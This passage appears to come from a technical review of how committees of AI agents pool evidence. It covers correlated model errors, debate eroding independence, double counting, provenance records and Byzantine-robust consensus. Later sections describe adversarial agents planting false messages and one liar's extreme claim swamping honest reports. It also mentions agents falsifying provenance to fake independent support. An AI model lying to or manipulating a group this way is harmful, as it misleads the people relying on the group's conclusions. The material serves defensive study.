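A larger jury becomes very good at finding out what the source indicates. It cannot find out whether the source is right.

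Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive a similar limit for agents whose judgement has a shared component. On each case, agent i gets a score of

√ρ W + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ

W is the same for every agent, εᵢ is the agent's own, and both are standard normal. The agent is right if its score falls below Φ⁻¹(p), where p is its accuracy and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Once W is fixed, the agents' errors are independent, so a very large majority is right whenever each agent is more likely right than wrong. This happens when √ρ W is below Φ⁻¹(p). The majority's error rate therefore approaches

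Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

which is above zero for any positive ρ. Agents that are each right 80% of the time would as a very large group still be wrong 13.9% of the time if ρ were 0.6, but only 0.4% of the time if it were 0.1. (The ρ in this model is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between right and wrong answers.)

To estimate ρ, Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models checked claims against evidence, looked for errors in math solutions and code, and separated true answers from common misconceptions. For pairs of open-weight models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6, close to the higher value in the example. For repeated samples from one model, the median ρ was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples reduced losses by only 0.001 on average. These figures exclude pairs in which one model approved or rejected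 almost everything, because ρ cannot be estimated from such votes.

The correlation can also depend on the state, which can make a split vote more favorable evidence than a unanimous one. As an extreme example, suppose three agents each approve good programs 80% of the time, independently. On faulty programs they always give the same verdict, and they approve 30% of the time. Unanimous approval then occurs for 51.2% of good programs and 30% of faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.7. Approval by exactly two agents never occurs for a faulty program, so it proves that the program is good.

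Li and Hai used their estimates to choose how many approvals a committee should require, given the losses from wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting something. On held-out cases, a simple majority rule had an average loss of 60.25. Accounting for the two kinds of loss but assuming independence reduced the average to 52.50, and accounting for the correlations as well reduced it to 50.77. Most of the improvement came from the first step, even though the correlations changed the chosen rule in 41% of cases.

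### Errors shared between models

Using different models should give more independent evidence than asking one model repeatedly, but the models' names and makers are unreliable guides to how much more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* examined 71 models in HELM, a collection of benchmark results. If two models chose at random among three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Two of Meta's Llama models, one built from the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 did so on 99.87%, though they have no publicly stated connection.

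Li and Hai also compared models by family. After adjusting for capability and task, they could not establish that models from the same family shared more errors on bad cases than models from different families. Measuring how often two models fail together on questions with known answers is therefore a better way to check for shared errors than comparing their developers.

Matching wrong answers hurt a majority vote more than wrong answers scattered across several options, which rarely win. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. If the models' errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 would be right about 98% of the time even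 if each model were right only 75% of the time.

He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) report less decisive evidence in *Minority Sentinel*. They had three models from different companies debate 1,754 questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the dissenter was right in 25.5% of these splits. He and colleagues attribute this to correlated errors. But if three independent agents were each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, the dissenter would be right in 30% of splits. If each question instead had three equally tempting wrong options, the figure would be about 12%. So 25.5% is evidence of shared errors only if most of the questions had several plausible wrong answers.

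Their other result is more informative. Having another language model read the debates and decide whether to overturn the majority lowered accuracy overall, as one would expect if that model tended to make the same mistakes as the debaters. A small statistical model trained on features such as who had changed position did better, and about 81% of the majority votes it overturned had been wrong.

### Dependence that conversation creates

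Agents that start with fairly independent errors can lose that independence by talking. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* by running the same agents with and without communication. They made 20 agents by combining four models of 8 to 14 billion parameters with five prompting styles, such as reasoning step by step or planning first. The agents answered questions from five benchmarks, both on their own and in four kinds of network. In a chain, each agent saw all the earlier agents' answers. In a debate, each agent saw every other agent's first answer and could revise its own. In a hub, one agent saw the others' independent answers. In a tree, answers passed upwards from pairs of agents.

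Two agents' correctness had a correlation of 0.354 even when they used different models and prompting styles and did not communicate. The table shows how much each feature added to this correlation.

| Feature | Added correlation |
|---|---|
| Chain | 0.179 |
| Debate | 0.118 |
| Same underlying model | 0.104 |
| Tree | 0.068 |
| Hub | 0.012 |
| Same prompting style | 0.009 |

The more answers the agents saw, the more their errors coincided. By the effective-number formula, 20 agents with a correlation of 0.354 are worth about 2.6 independent ones, and putting them in a chain reduces this to 1.8. Asking one model to play several roles adds very little independence, since agents with different prompting styles had almost the same correlation as agents with the same style. The estimate for sharing a model is less reliable than those for communication, because practically none of the variation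 between pairs was attributed to it, which is odd for an effect of that size.

A small change in average accuracy can hide how many agents communication corrects and misleads. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, joining a chain misled 32% of the agents that had been right and corrected 9% of those that had been wrong. Because far more agents started out wrong, the two effects nearly cancelled, and accuracy rose by 0.6 points. On school mathematics problems, the chain corrected 55% of wrong agents and misled 6% of right ones.

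Higher correlation sometimes made the share of votes a better measure of confidence. Without communication, wrong agents often chose different wrong answers, so the winning answer was more reliable than its share of the votes suggested. Debate increased that share, and the mean calibration error fell from 18.0% to 14.6%. In the chain, the error rose to 19.5%, mostly because of TruthfulQA, where agents converged on the misconceptions the benchmark tests for. The confidence that a given share of votes justifies therefore depends on how the agents came to agree.

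Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to make this adjustment. Its inputs include who saw whose answers, how often each pair of agents had failed together on similar questions, and how the agents voted when working alone. It gave a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 83.6% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the best earlier method. Most of this gain came from the other inputs, since adding the votes from agents working alone contributed only 0.6 points. The method needs many past questions with known answers.

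*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of talking from the effect of thinking for longer. Three copies of a model answered each question and then debated for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the same three agents reconsidered their answers for three rounds without seeing one another's. The researchers applied the effective-number formula for three agents, 3/(1 + 2r), where r is the correlation between the agents' right and wrong answers.

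| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gain of debate over the first vote (points) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Rise in unanimous wrong answers, compared with reflection (points) | 3.1 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Effective number of agents after debate | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Effective number of agents after reflection | 1.31 | 1.62 | 1.27 |

Llama's gain in accuracy was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the correlation arises because some questions are easy for every agent and others are hard for every agent. Batra and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions on which the agents had initially disagreed, and continued the exchange for twelve rounds. The three debaters were then worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent agents, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for groups that only reflected. By then, at least 94% of the debating groups were unanimous, compared with about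 36% of the reflecting groups.

Much of this agreement came from agents joining the initial majority. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases, depending on the model. When the initial majority was wrong, the Qwen and Llama groups unanimously adopted its answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% after reflection.

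Batra and colleagues also forced agents that were about to change their answers to respond after reading the others' messages but before writing any reasoning. For Qwen, this forced answer matched the eventual one in 65% of changes during debate, compared with 22% during reflection. The written reasoning in a debate may therefore often justify a choice the agent had already made, so three separate arguments for an answer do not show that three agents reached it independently. All three models were small, and every agent read every other agent's messages, so larger models or sparser networks may lose less independence.

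Agents can lose their independence even when they reason well. If three agents with independent 70% reports pool them perfectly, they will always be right or wrong together. Their effective number falls from 3 to 1, and unanimous wrong answers rise from 2.7% to 21.6% of cases, although the group has lost no evidence. The harm comes from counting their final answers as three new reports. If the original reports were two yeses and a no, the exact posterior for yes is 0.70, but an observer who sees only the three final yeses and treats them as independent will put it at 0.927.

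## Preventing double counting

An observer who knows that three final yes answers came from one discussion will not mistake them for three new reports. What a recipient can do about double counting therefore depends on how much it knows about how its reports are related. The less it knows, the more evidence it has to discard to be sure of avoiding it.

### Subtracting what both sides already have

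The easiest case is one where two agents know exactly what they have in common. If the shared evidence and each agent's private evidence are conditionally independent, then

combined log-odds = A's log-odds + B's log-odds − log-odds of the shared part

The sum counts the shared part twice, so the subtraction removes one copy. Corrected Bayesian pooling does the same with the agents' shared starting belief.

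Sensor networks apply this formula using a channel filter, which Grime and Durrant-Whyte described in 1994. Each link between two sensors has its own filter, which keeps a running total of the information that has already passed over the link in either direction. When one sensor sends its whole belief, the other adds it to its own belief and subtracts the filter's total. The combined belief then becomes the filter's new total.

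Suppose A and B start with a 50:50 prior, and each has one independent yes report that is 70% reliable. After they exchange beliefs, both have log-odds of 1.695, and the filter stores the same value. A then gets another independent yes report of the same reliability, updates to 2.542 and sends that number to B. B adds it to its own 1.695 and subtracts the filter's 1.695, which gives 2.542, or a probability of 0.927. Without the subtraction, B would reach 4.236, or 0.986, as if it had five independent reports instead of three.

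As in Pearl's broadcasting scheme, the subtraction gives the wrong result if the sender and receiver have different records of which messages arrived. If A's last message is lost but A records it as delivered, A will subtract its own newest report when B next writes, and fall back to 1.695.

A channel filter also tracks only its own link, so it is exact on a tree but fails on a loop. In the triangle of agents with one yes each, suppose A and B exchange beliefs first, so each has two reports. B and C exchange next, so each has all three. When C then writes to A, the filter between them is empty because they have not communicated before. A adds C's three reports to its own two, counts five and reaches a posterior of 0.986 instead of the exact 0.927.

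Labeling each report solves this problem. If C sends a list of three labeled reports instead of one total, A can see that it already has two of them and add only the third. This works on any network, but the lists get longer as evidence accumulates, and every agent has to preserve the labels when it passes evidence on.

### When the overlap is unknown

Engineers often know that two estimates may overlap without knowing by how much. In 1997 Julier and Uhlmann published a rule for this case, covariance intersection. Let a and b be two agents' estimates of the same set of quantities, and let A and B be their covariance matrices, which hold the variances of the errors and the covariances between them. The combined estimate c and its covariance matrix C are

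C⁻¹ = wA⁻¹ + (1 − w)B⁻¹

c = C[wA⁻¹a + (1 − w)B⁻¹b]

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the user normally picks the value that makes C smallest, for example by minimising the sum of the variances. If the errors were independent, the correct formula would give both agents a weight of 1. Because the weights here add up to 1, the rule never overstates certainty, however the two agents' errors are correlated, provided that neither agent understated its own errors.

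Suppose one agent knows a firm's sales well and another knows its costs. The first estimates revenue at 100 million with an error variance of 4, and costs at 70 million with a variance of 16. The second estimates revenue at 110 million with a variance of 16, and costs at 60 million with a variance of 4. Each agent's revenue error is uncorrelated with its cost error. By symmetry, the best w is one half, and the combined estimates are 102 million for revenue and 62 million for costs, each with a stated variance of 6.4.

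The formula for independent errors gives the same two estimates but a variance of 3.2. That is correct if the agents' errors are independent, but the true variance is 5.76 if they are perfectly correlated. The table shows how often a 95% interval for revenue would contain the true value, assuming normal errors.

| Formula | Stated variance | Coverage if errors are independent | Coverage if errors are perfectly correlated |
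|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes independence | 3.2 | 95.0% | 85.6% |
| Covariance intersection | 6.4 | 99.4% | 96.1% |

So covariance intersection is safe in both cases, but when the errors are independent, it understates the information in the combined estimate by half. The estimate itself is no less accurate in this symmetrical example, but anyone who then combines it with a third report will give it half the weight it should have.

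The rule is even less useful for a single quantity, because C is smallest when w is 0 or 1, which means keeping the more precise estimate and discarding the other.

The counterpart for probabilities is logarithmic pooling with weights that add up to 1. Suppose two agents share evidence worth s on the log-odds scale, and also have private evidence worth a and b. Their weighted average is

w(s + a) + (1 − w)(s + b) = s + wa + (1 − w)b

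Averaging counts shared evidence exactly once, without anyone having to identify it, but gives private evidence too little weight. With two independent 70% reports, averaging gives an expected Brier score of 0.193, compared with 0.181 for exact pooling and 0.210 for a single report. Averaging therefore loses about two fifths of the improvement that the second report could provide.

Averaging wastes more independent evidence as the group grows. If ten independent agents split seven to three in favour of yes, the exact posterior is 0.967, while an equal-weighted average of their log-odds gives 0.584. A group that averages to guard against copied messages will therefore rarely reach a confident conclusion.

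Knowing part of the correlation structure allows a better estimate. Shao and colleagues mention split covariance intersection, which separates the part of an error known to be independent from the part whose correlation is unknown and treats only the second part cautiously.

### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

If agents don't disclose who copied from whom, their past answers may reveal it. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava developed a method to detect copying among data sources, such as websites, that list the same facts and often take them from one another. Two good sources will agree on most facts because the facts are true. But there are usually many ways to be wrong, so two sources that make the same rare mistake probably did not make it independently.

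A simple version of the model shows how much stronger a shared mistake is than a shared correct answer as evidence of copying. Assume that each source is right 80% of the time and that every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. A copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source and answers the rest independently.

| On one question | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
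|---|---|---|---|
| Both give the right answer | 0.640 | 0.768 | 1.2 |
| Both give the same wrong answer | 0.004 | 0.161 | 40 |
| They give different answers | 0.356 | 0.071 | 0.2 |

Suppose two sources have answered twelve questions. Both were right on nine, gave the same wrong answer on two and disagreed on one. Multiplying the ratios gives about 1,670 in favor of copying. Even if only one pair of sources in a hundred involves copying, the odds that this pair does are about 17 to 1. Almost all of the evidence for copying comes from the two shared mistakes.

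The method requires knowing which answers are mistakes. Dong and co-workers estimate the truth and the copying together, alternating between the two. But if copies of a mistake outnumber the right answer, the method may label the mistake as true, and sharing it then barely counts as evidence of copying. The method also gets little evidence from very accurate sources, which make few mistakes to share, or from yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. With one wrong answer per question instead of ten, the ratio for a shared mistake drops from 40 to 4.2.

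When a misconception is common, independent sources often make the same mistake. If one wrong answer accounts for 90% of all mistakes, the ratio for sharing it is about 4.6, and a detector that still uses 40 will wrongly flag independent sources as copiers. This problem makes copying hard to detect among language models. In the test on Colombian law, the models usually made the same mistakes, presumably without having seen one another's answers.

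Two models whose errors are correlated should get less combined weight than two independent ones, but neither should be deleted as a copy, because it may have read a document that the other hasn't. An agent that an orchestrator has just created has no history of its own to examine. The best available substitute is the record of the model it runs on, which can reveal shared habits but not whether this agent has just read another agent's answer.

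### What a provenance record establishes

A provenance record lists what went into each report, which removes some of the guesswork. Bara represents it as a diagram with arrows from documents, datasets, models and earlier reports to whatever an agent made from them. Following the arrows backwards leads to the original observations or documents, called the evidence roots.

The strongest conclusion such a record can support is that a report adds no information. If an agent produced its report using only reports the recipient already has and inputs unrelated to the state, the recipient's belief should not change, however different the new report looks.

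More often, the record shows that two agents read the same source separately. The recipient then knows that their reports are dependent, but not how much information the second one adds. To work that out, it also needs to know how much of the error comes from the source and how much from the agents' readings, because the effective number of reports depends on that split.

In a simulation by Bara, the source's error and each reading error had the same variance. With 32 readings of one source, 95% intervals from a formula that used a record of each reading's source and the correct variances contained the true value 95.0% of the time, compared with 38.1% for a formula that treated every reading as new evidence. Sixteen reports carried 0.332 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) about the state if they came from one source and 1.099 if they came from sixteen. The second formula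 counted 1.099 nats in both cases.

A record cannot show that two reports are independent, because they may share a root that is missing from it. For example, two datasets with different names may sample the same population, two sensors may pick up the same interference, and two documents may both draw on a third that nobody logged.

The record may also be false, since an agent or its operator can easily leave out a source to make a report look like independent support. Some honest parties will also have reasons to keep their sources private. Bara suggests that they may need a way to show that their sources don't overlap without revealing them, but he leaves this as an open problem.

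Language models also draw on the knowledge in their weights, a source that document records usually miss. Suppose two agents running on the same model read different memos about a well-known company, and both adjust their estimates towards a figure from the model's training data. Their records would list two separate roots but omit the training figure, a third root that both reports share.

Bara checked his invented companies for this problem by asking the model to estimate each firm's revenue from its name alone. Its typical error was 5.1 times that of a fixed guess, and its estimates correlated at 0.165 with the true figures, below the 0.20 limit he had set in advance. For real companies, a designer would have to assume that the model already has some information about them.

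Even a complete and honest record helps only if the recipient uses it. Shao and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies, which found that language models can recognise that reports share an origin, or notice cues to their reliability, and still not use that information.

### Telling a model to count each source once

The obvious way to make a model use such a record is to tell it to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on cases where they could calculate the right answer exactly. In each case, an unknown fact was either 0 or 1, and the stated prior probability that it was 1 was 25%, 50% or 75%. Two sources independently formed a view of the fact, and each issued three reports. Reports usually repeated their source's view but sometimes flipped it by mistake. Any single report was right 65% of the time.

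The dependence between reports from one source varied, and was measured as the correlation between one report being right and another being right. At 0 the reports are independent and share only a source label, while at 1 they are always identical. Between these extremes, a second report that agrees with the first adds some evidence, and a third adds less. With a dependence of 0.3, for example, the second agreeing report is worth 0.53 of an independent one and the third 0.18, so the three together are worth 1.70 independent reports.

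A rule that counts each source once will therefore be wrong at every level below 1, and Shao and colleagues could calculate the size of the error before running any model. The last three columns of the table give the expected increase in Brier score over the exact posterior for three simple rules.

| Dependence | Right weight of three agreeing reports | Belief they justify from 50:50 | Cost of counting the first report only | Cost of counting the majority once | Cost of counting all three |
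|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 | 0.0092 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 | 0.0209 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.0296 |

Taking a source's majority view is better than taking its first report because the first report is sometimes in the minority. When a source's reports split two to one, counting the majority view once happens to be exactly right at every level of dependence below 1. But the instruction in the experiment told the model to use only each source's earliest original report, count it once, treating it as right with the stated probability, and ignore the source's other lines. All six reports stayed in the prompt.

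Four commercial models answered 2,976 cases, 744 at each level, with and without the instruction. The table shows how much the instruction improved the expected Brier score. Negative numbers mean the instruction made the answers worse.

| Dependence | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0440 | −0.0441 | −0.0295 | +0.0140 |
| 0.3 | −0.0228 | −0.0230 | −0.0066 | +0.0022 |
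| 0.6 | −0.0123 | −0.0123 | +0.0095 | +0.0047 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.0302 | +0.0030 |

Opus and Sol followed the instruction to within 0.001 in every case. Without it, they had already given the exact posterior in all but three cases between them, so following it could only make their answers worse. Where the reports were independent, following the instruction meant discarding four good reports out of six. This worsened their expected score from about 0.133 to 0.177, the same score they would have had if they had never received those four reports.

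Haiku also followed the instruction closely, but its baseline was different. Without the instruction, it gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level, especially when they were identical. With the instruction, it made the rule's error instead, which was larger than its original error when the reports were independent and smaller when they were copies.

Luna tended to ignore the reports and repeat the prior. With independent reports, the rule called for an answer different from the prior in 415 cases, and Luna gave that answer in one of them. Its score still improved, because the instruction moved some of its answers away from the prior and, on average, in the right direction. At the other three levels, its gains were too small to distinguish from zero. Ranking the four models by how well they followed the instruction would not give the same order as ranking them by how much it improved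 their scores.

Two open-weight models also gave mixed results. Qwen2.5-32B rarely matched the rule's output but improved at every level, with the largest gain, 0.0778, when the reports were identical. Gemma 3 27B worsened by 0.0255 when the reports were independent but improved by 0.0429 when they were identical.

Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, in which they told the model that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may add something, and that it should avoid counting these reports too much or too little. Among the four commercial models, this note never worsened results by more than 0.0002 or improved them by more than 0.0066. Listing the reports under source headings made little difference on average.

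The experiment is unusually favourable to strong models because the prompt contains every number they need. In a follow-up on 998 of the cases, the prompt left out most of these numbers and described the dependence only in words, as one of four levels. Opus then matched the exact posterior in 319 cases and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 with the original prompt. Part of that drop was unavoidable because the exact posterior depends on the omitted numbers.

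A developer whose prompts lack such numbers therefore can't assume that a strong model does better without the instruction. Shao and colleagues propose running the model with and without the instruction on questions with known answers and comparing the Brier scores. This test doesn't require an exact posterior, but they recommend repeating it whenever the model or the prompt changes.

### A router that removes repeats

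An instruction leaves the repeated text in the model's input, but a system can instead remove the repeats before the model reads them. *Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) presents a router that does this for every message in a group. The method is named after models of the brain in which inhibition cancels strong inputs that many neurons share and lets weak ones through.

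They tested it on hidden profiles, a type of task that the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985 and that HiddenBench also uses. In a hidden profile, the evidence that everyone has favours a wrong answer, or at least doesn't reveal the right one. The group can find the right answer only by combining its members' private evidence. In Siboni and colleagues' example, several agents diagnose a patient with chest pain. They all read a chart that suggests a heart attack. Three of them have each received one further test result, and together these results point to a tear in the aorta.

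In an ordinary discussion, nearly every message repeats the chart and the diagnosis it suggests. The router follows three rules instead:

1. It forwards evidence and not messages. When an agent's message restates a sentence from that agent's own evidence, the router sends on the original sentence and drops the agent's reasoning and answer.
2. It delivers each sentence at most once per round, however many agents restate it.
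3. It delivers a sentence only to agents whose own evidence doesn't include it.

The router decides whether a message restates a sentence by checking the message for that sentence's distinctive words, so it needs no training or extra model calls.

The main experiment used groups of 4 to 32 agents, all running either Qwen3-8B or Olmo-3-7B. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer over six rounds, and the group voted at the end. In the ordinary groups, each agent read the latest messages of six randomly chosen peers per round. The tasks came from HiddenBench, from navigation puzzles in which the commonly known roads lead to the wrong place or nowhere, and from MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs.

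Averaged over group sizes, the router raised accuracy by 39 to 77 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the model, and used 10 to 46% fewer tokens. Two small commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, gained 63 and 59 points on HiddenBench. Gains this large were possible because ordinary discussion did worse than guessing. HiddenBench offers three or four options per question, but groups of 16 Qwen agents were right only 6% of the time because the evidence they had in common kept leading them to the same wrong option.

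Siboni and colleagues then changed one part of the router at a time. The table gives the accuracy of groups of 16.

| What each agent receives (accuracy, %) | HiddenBench, Qwen | HiddenBench, Olmo | Puzzles, Qwen | Puzzles, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from six peers | 6 | 16 | 11 | 10 |
| A model's summary of all messages | 3 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Random evidence sentences, as many as the router sends | 6 | 11 | 12 | 5 |
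| Every restated sentence, with all repeats | 53 | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Every restated sentence once, even if the agent already has it | 75 | 70 | 84 | 68 |
| The full router | 86 | 79 | 90 | 81 |

Repetition explains much of the gain. A shorter inbox doesn't, since the summary and the random sample were just as short and didn't help. In a separate test without discussion, single agents received all the private evidence. Adding eight copies of each common sentence, which told them nothing new, cut Qwen's accuracy on the puzzles from 75% to 25%. This drop is hard to explain except as double counting, or at least distraction by text that deserved no weight.

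Removing the senders' opinions was just as important. When the router sent the evidence with each sender's reasoning and answer, accuracy on HiddenBench fell from 88% to 44% for Qwen and to 54% for Olmo. Forwarding the sender's own wording of a sentence instead of the original lowered accuracy by 35 to 51 points, but forwarding a neutral paraphrase of the original lowered it by at most 2. The senders had often distorted the evidence to fit their answer. In one example, a community centre had a chemical leak and was safe only for short visits according to the evidence, but the sender wrote that it was confirmed safe for a full day.

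Cancelling repeats also lets every agent hear from the whole group, because it shortens what each agent has to read. In HiddenBench with 64 agents, each agent's inbox would have held 3,641 tokens of restated evidence per round, but the router delivered only 85 of them. If an agent instead heard from six random peers out of 63, it would have less than a 10% chance per round of hearing from the one that holds a particular fact.

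The router also helped teams in which a single lead agent decides. Leads were right at most 5% of the time with ordinary messages and 36 to 68% of the time with the router. They still did 16 to 45 points worse than a vote among peers, even though the lead in a team with one layer of workers had received 81 to 91% of the private evidence by the end.

All these tasks favor the router's approach. The researchers kept only puzzles and MuSiQue questions that a model could solve with all the evidence but not with the common part alone. The gain would presumably be much smaller on ordinary questions, where the common evidence usually supports the right answer. If all the evidence fits into one prompt, giving all of it to every agent is a simple alternative. On the development questions with groups of 16, this scored slightly higher than the router on HiddenBench (91% against 88% for both models)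 and much higher on MuSiQue (81% against 57% for Qwen).

The router performed poorly when larger groups needed more facts to solve a problem. In problems where a quarter of the agents each held one essential fact, Qwen's accuracy fell from 99% with 8 agents to 17% with 64. With 64 agents, only 13% of inboxes contained every missing fact, and even the agents that received them all usually failed to combine them.

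The router also detects repeats more crudely than exact pooling requires. It identifies evidence by its wording, so it would count two agents' independent observations as one if they were recorded in the same words, and would count two different sentences derived from one document as two. Siboni and colleagues acknowledge that less tidy settings need reliable provenance to tell these cases apart. In one test, they replaced word matching with source tags that the agents had to cite. This worked about as well on HiddenBench and slightly worse on MuSiQue, but scored 15 to 16 points lower on the puzzles. The router also cannot withdraw a sentence that later turns out to be wrong, and it would drop useful work that appears in no original document, such as code or a plan.

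The router doesn't check whether evidence is true. When one agent in a group of 16 received a false "official update" favouring the wrong answer, accuracy fell from 88% to 82% for Qwen and to 79% for Olmo. Agents that had all the evidence from the start, including the false sentence, did much worse, falling from 91% to 57% for Qwen and to 42% for Olmo. The router limited the damage because it passed the sentence on only if the agent that held it restated it. The test used a single false sentence from an agent that believed it, whereas an agent trying to deceive the group would make sure to restate it.

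## False messages and false identities

An adversary can state a lie with whatever confidence moves the group most. The damage depends on what the adversary controls. If it controls one agent, it can falsify that agent's reports. If it controls a link between two honest agents, it can alter or drop their messages. If it controls several agents, it can make them support one another's lies. An adversary that can create identities can also control how many agents the group appears to have.

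A Byzantine agent is one that can send any message, including different messages to different neighbours. The name comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease about generals who must agree on a plan although some are traitors. The definition covers malfunctioning agents as well as malicious ones, and a guarantee against Byzantine agents has to hold for the worst messages they could send. Experiments usually test much milder behaviour, such as an agent that keeps arguing for one wrong answer.

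### One lie against eight honest reports

Adding log-odds is fragile because each sender chooses how much weight its own report gets. Suppose the prior is 50:50 and eight agents with independent evidence each report a 70% probability of yes. Their log-odds add up to 6.778, which gives a pooled probability of 0.999. A ninth agent has no evidence but claims that the probability of yes is 0.001, which has log-odds of −6.907. This lowers the total to −0.128 and the pooled probability to 0.468. If the ninth agent had claimed a probability of exactly zero, no number of honest reports could have outweighed it.

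The sum is wrong because it takes the claim at face value. The message's weight as evidence should depend on how likely the group was to receive it under each answer, and a liar would send it under both. Suppose 5% of agents are liars who always claim 0.001, and an honest agent makes that claim 2% of the time if the answer is "no" and 0.002% of the time if it is "yes". The group then receives this message with probability 0.069 if the answer is "no" and 0.050 if it is "yes". The message favours "no" by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 999, and the pooled belief in "yes" stays at 0.998.

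Most groups don't know how common liars are, so they use cruder protections. A group can cap each report, for example by treating anything above 0.90 as 0.90 and anything below 0.10 as 0.10. It can also take the median report, or drop the highest and lowest reports and add up the rest.

| Pooling rule | Belief with eight honest reports and one lie | Belief with nine honest reports |
|---|---|---|
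| Exact posterior from the honest reports | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Sum of the log-odds | 0.468 | 0.9995 |
| Sum with a cap of 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.9995 |
| Median | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Sum after trimming one report from each end | 0.997 | 0.997 |

If nobody lies and all nine reports are 70% reliable, the cap doesn't reduce accuracy and trimming barely reduces it. The median is much less accurate because it ignores corroboration. Its expected Brier score is 0.130, compared with 0.075 for exact pooling. Multiplying the median's log-odds by nine would restore the lost confidence when all the reports agree, but it would also turn a five-to-four split into a belief of 0.9995, when the right belief is 0.70.

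The cap and trimming reduce accuracy when honest agents differ in how much they know. Suppose the ninth agent is honest and has found a document that is very strong evidence for no. The nine numbers are the same as before, but now 0.468 is the exact posterior. The evidence is almost evenly balanced, yet the cap and trimming leave the group almost certain of yes. No rule that uses only the numbers can distinguish this case from the lie, so someone has to look at the document.

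Each rule also works only up to a certain number of liars. With two liars, trimming one report from each end leaves one lie in, and the belief falls to 0.274. With the cap at 0.90, four liars lower the belief to 0.118. The median stays within the range of the honest reports as long as honest agents outnumber liars.

### How a lie travels

On a tree, a lying agent controls everything that passes through it. In the chain A–B–C, suppose A and C each have a 70% report of yes, and B tells both of them that the probability of yes is 0.001. A's belief in yes falls to 0.002. A never learns that C's report also favors yes, because B doesn't pass that report on. B could also tell A one thing and C another, and neither would notice.

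Adding a link between A and C makes A's error worse if the agents keep adding log-odds under the exclusion rule. C then passes B's lie to A along with its own report, so the lie reaches A twice. A's belief drops from 0.002 to 0.000005 because C appears to confirm what B said. An extra path helps only if agents keep the original reports separate, so that A can see that C's evidence supports yes and that C's "no" came from B.

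In *MPAS*, Yu, Jia and colleagues similarly argue against having networked language models speak in a fixed order, because information then often depends on a few critical agents. In their design, all agents exchange messages in parallel, over networks that may contain loops. This design resisted planted misinformation better than the fixed-order designs in 94.4% of their tests.

### How many liars a group can tolerate

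Three agents cannot always protect themselves against one liar, even if they are all linked. Suppose B tells A "yes", but C tells A that B said "no". A cannot tell whether B sent them different answers or C is lying about what it heard. With a fourth agent, D, the three recipients can compare what B told them and go with the majority. If B sent two of them "yes" and one "no", all three see the same two-to-one split. If C lies about what it heard, A and D still form a majority for what B actually said.

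*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) recounts the general result that N agents can guarantee agreement despite B Byzantine ones among them if and only if N is at least 3B + 1. This holds when every agent can message every other, messages arrive on time, and recipients can always identify the sender. Exact agreement also takes at least B + 1 rounds.

If some agents have no direct link, the network's connectivity must exceed 2B as well. Connectivity is the smallest number of agents whose removal would cut the network in two. Any two agents then have at least 2B + 1 separate routes between them. The liars can tamper with at most B of these routes, so if a message is sent along all of them, most copies arrive unchanged.

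The 3B + 1 limit applies to agents that cannot prove to a third party what they heard. If B had signed its messages, A and C could compare them and prove that B had said two different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed that with unforgeable signatures, honest agents can always agree on what a given sender said, no matter how many traitors there are.

All these results are about agreement. They guarantee that honest agents end up with the same value, which may still be false.

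### Trimming on a sparse network

Relaying and comparing every message requires a lot of communication, so engineers often use a local rule. LeBlanc and colleagues (2013) analysed a version of DeGroot averaging in which each agent ignores up to F neighbours' values above its own and up to F below it, then averages the rest. The rule is designed for networks in which no honest agent has more than F Byzantine neighbours. This assumption doesn't limit the total, so a large network could contain many Byzantine agents as long as they are spread out.

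High connectivity does not guarantee that agents using this rule will converge. For example, suppose there are two groups of four agents, and each agent is linked to the other members of its own group and to one partner in the other group. Everyone in one group starts at 10, and everyone in the other starts at 20. With F equal to 1, every agent discards its partner's value as an outlier, so the groups never converge, even though nobody is lying. The network has a connectivity of 4, which would be enough for a more elaborate procedure to cope with one liar.

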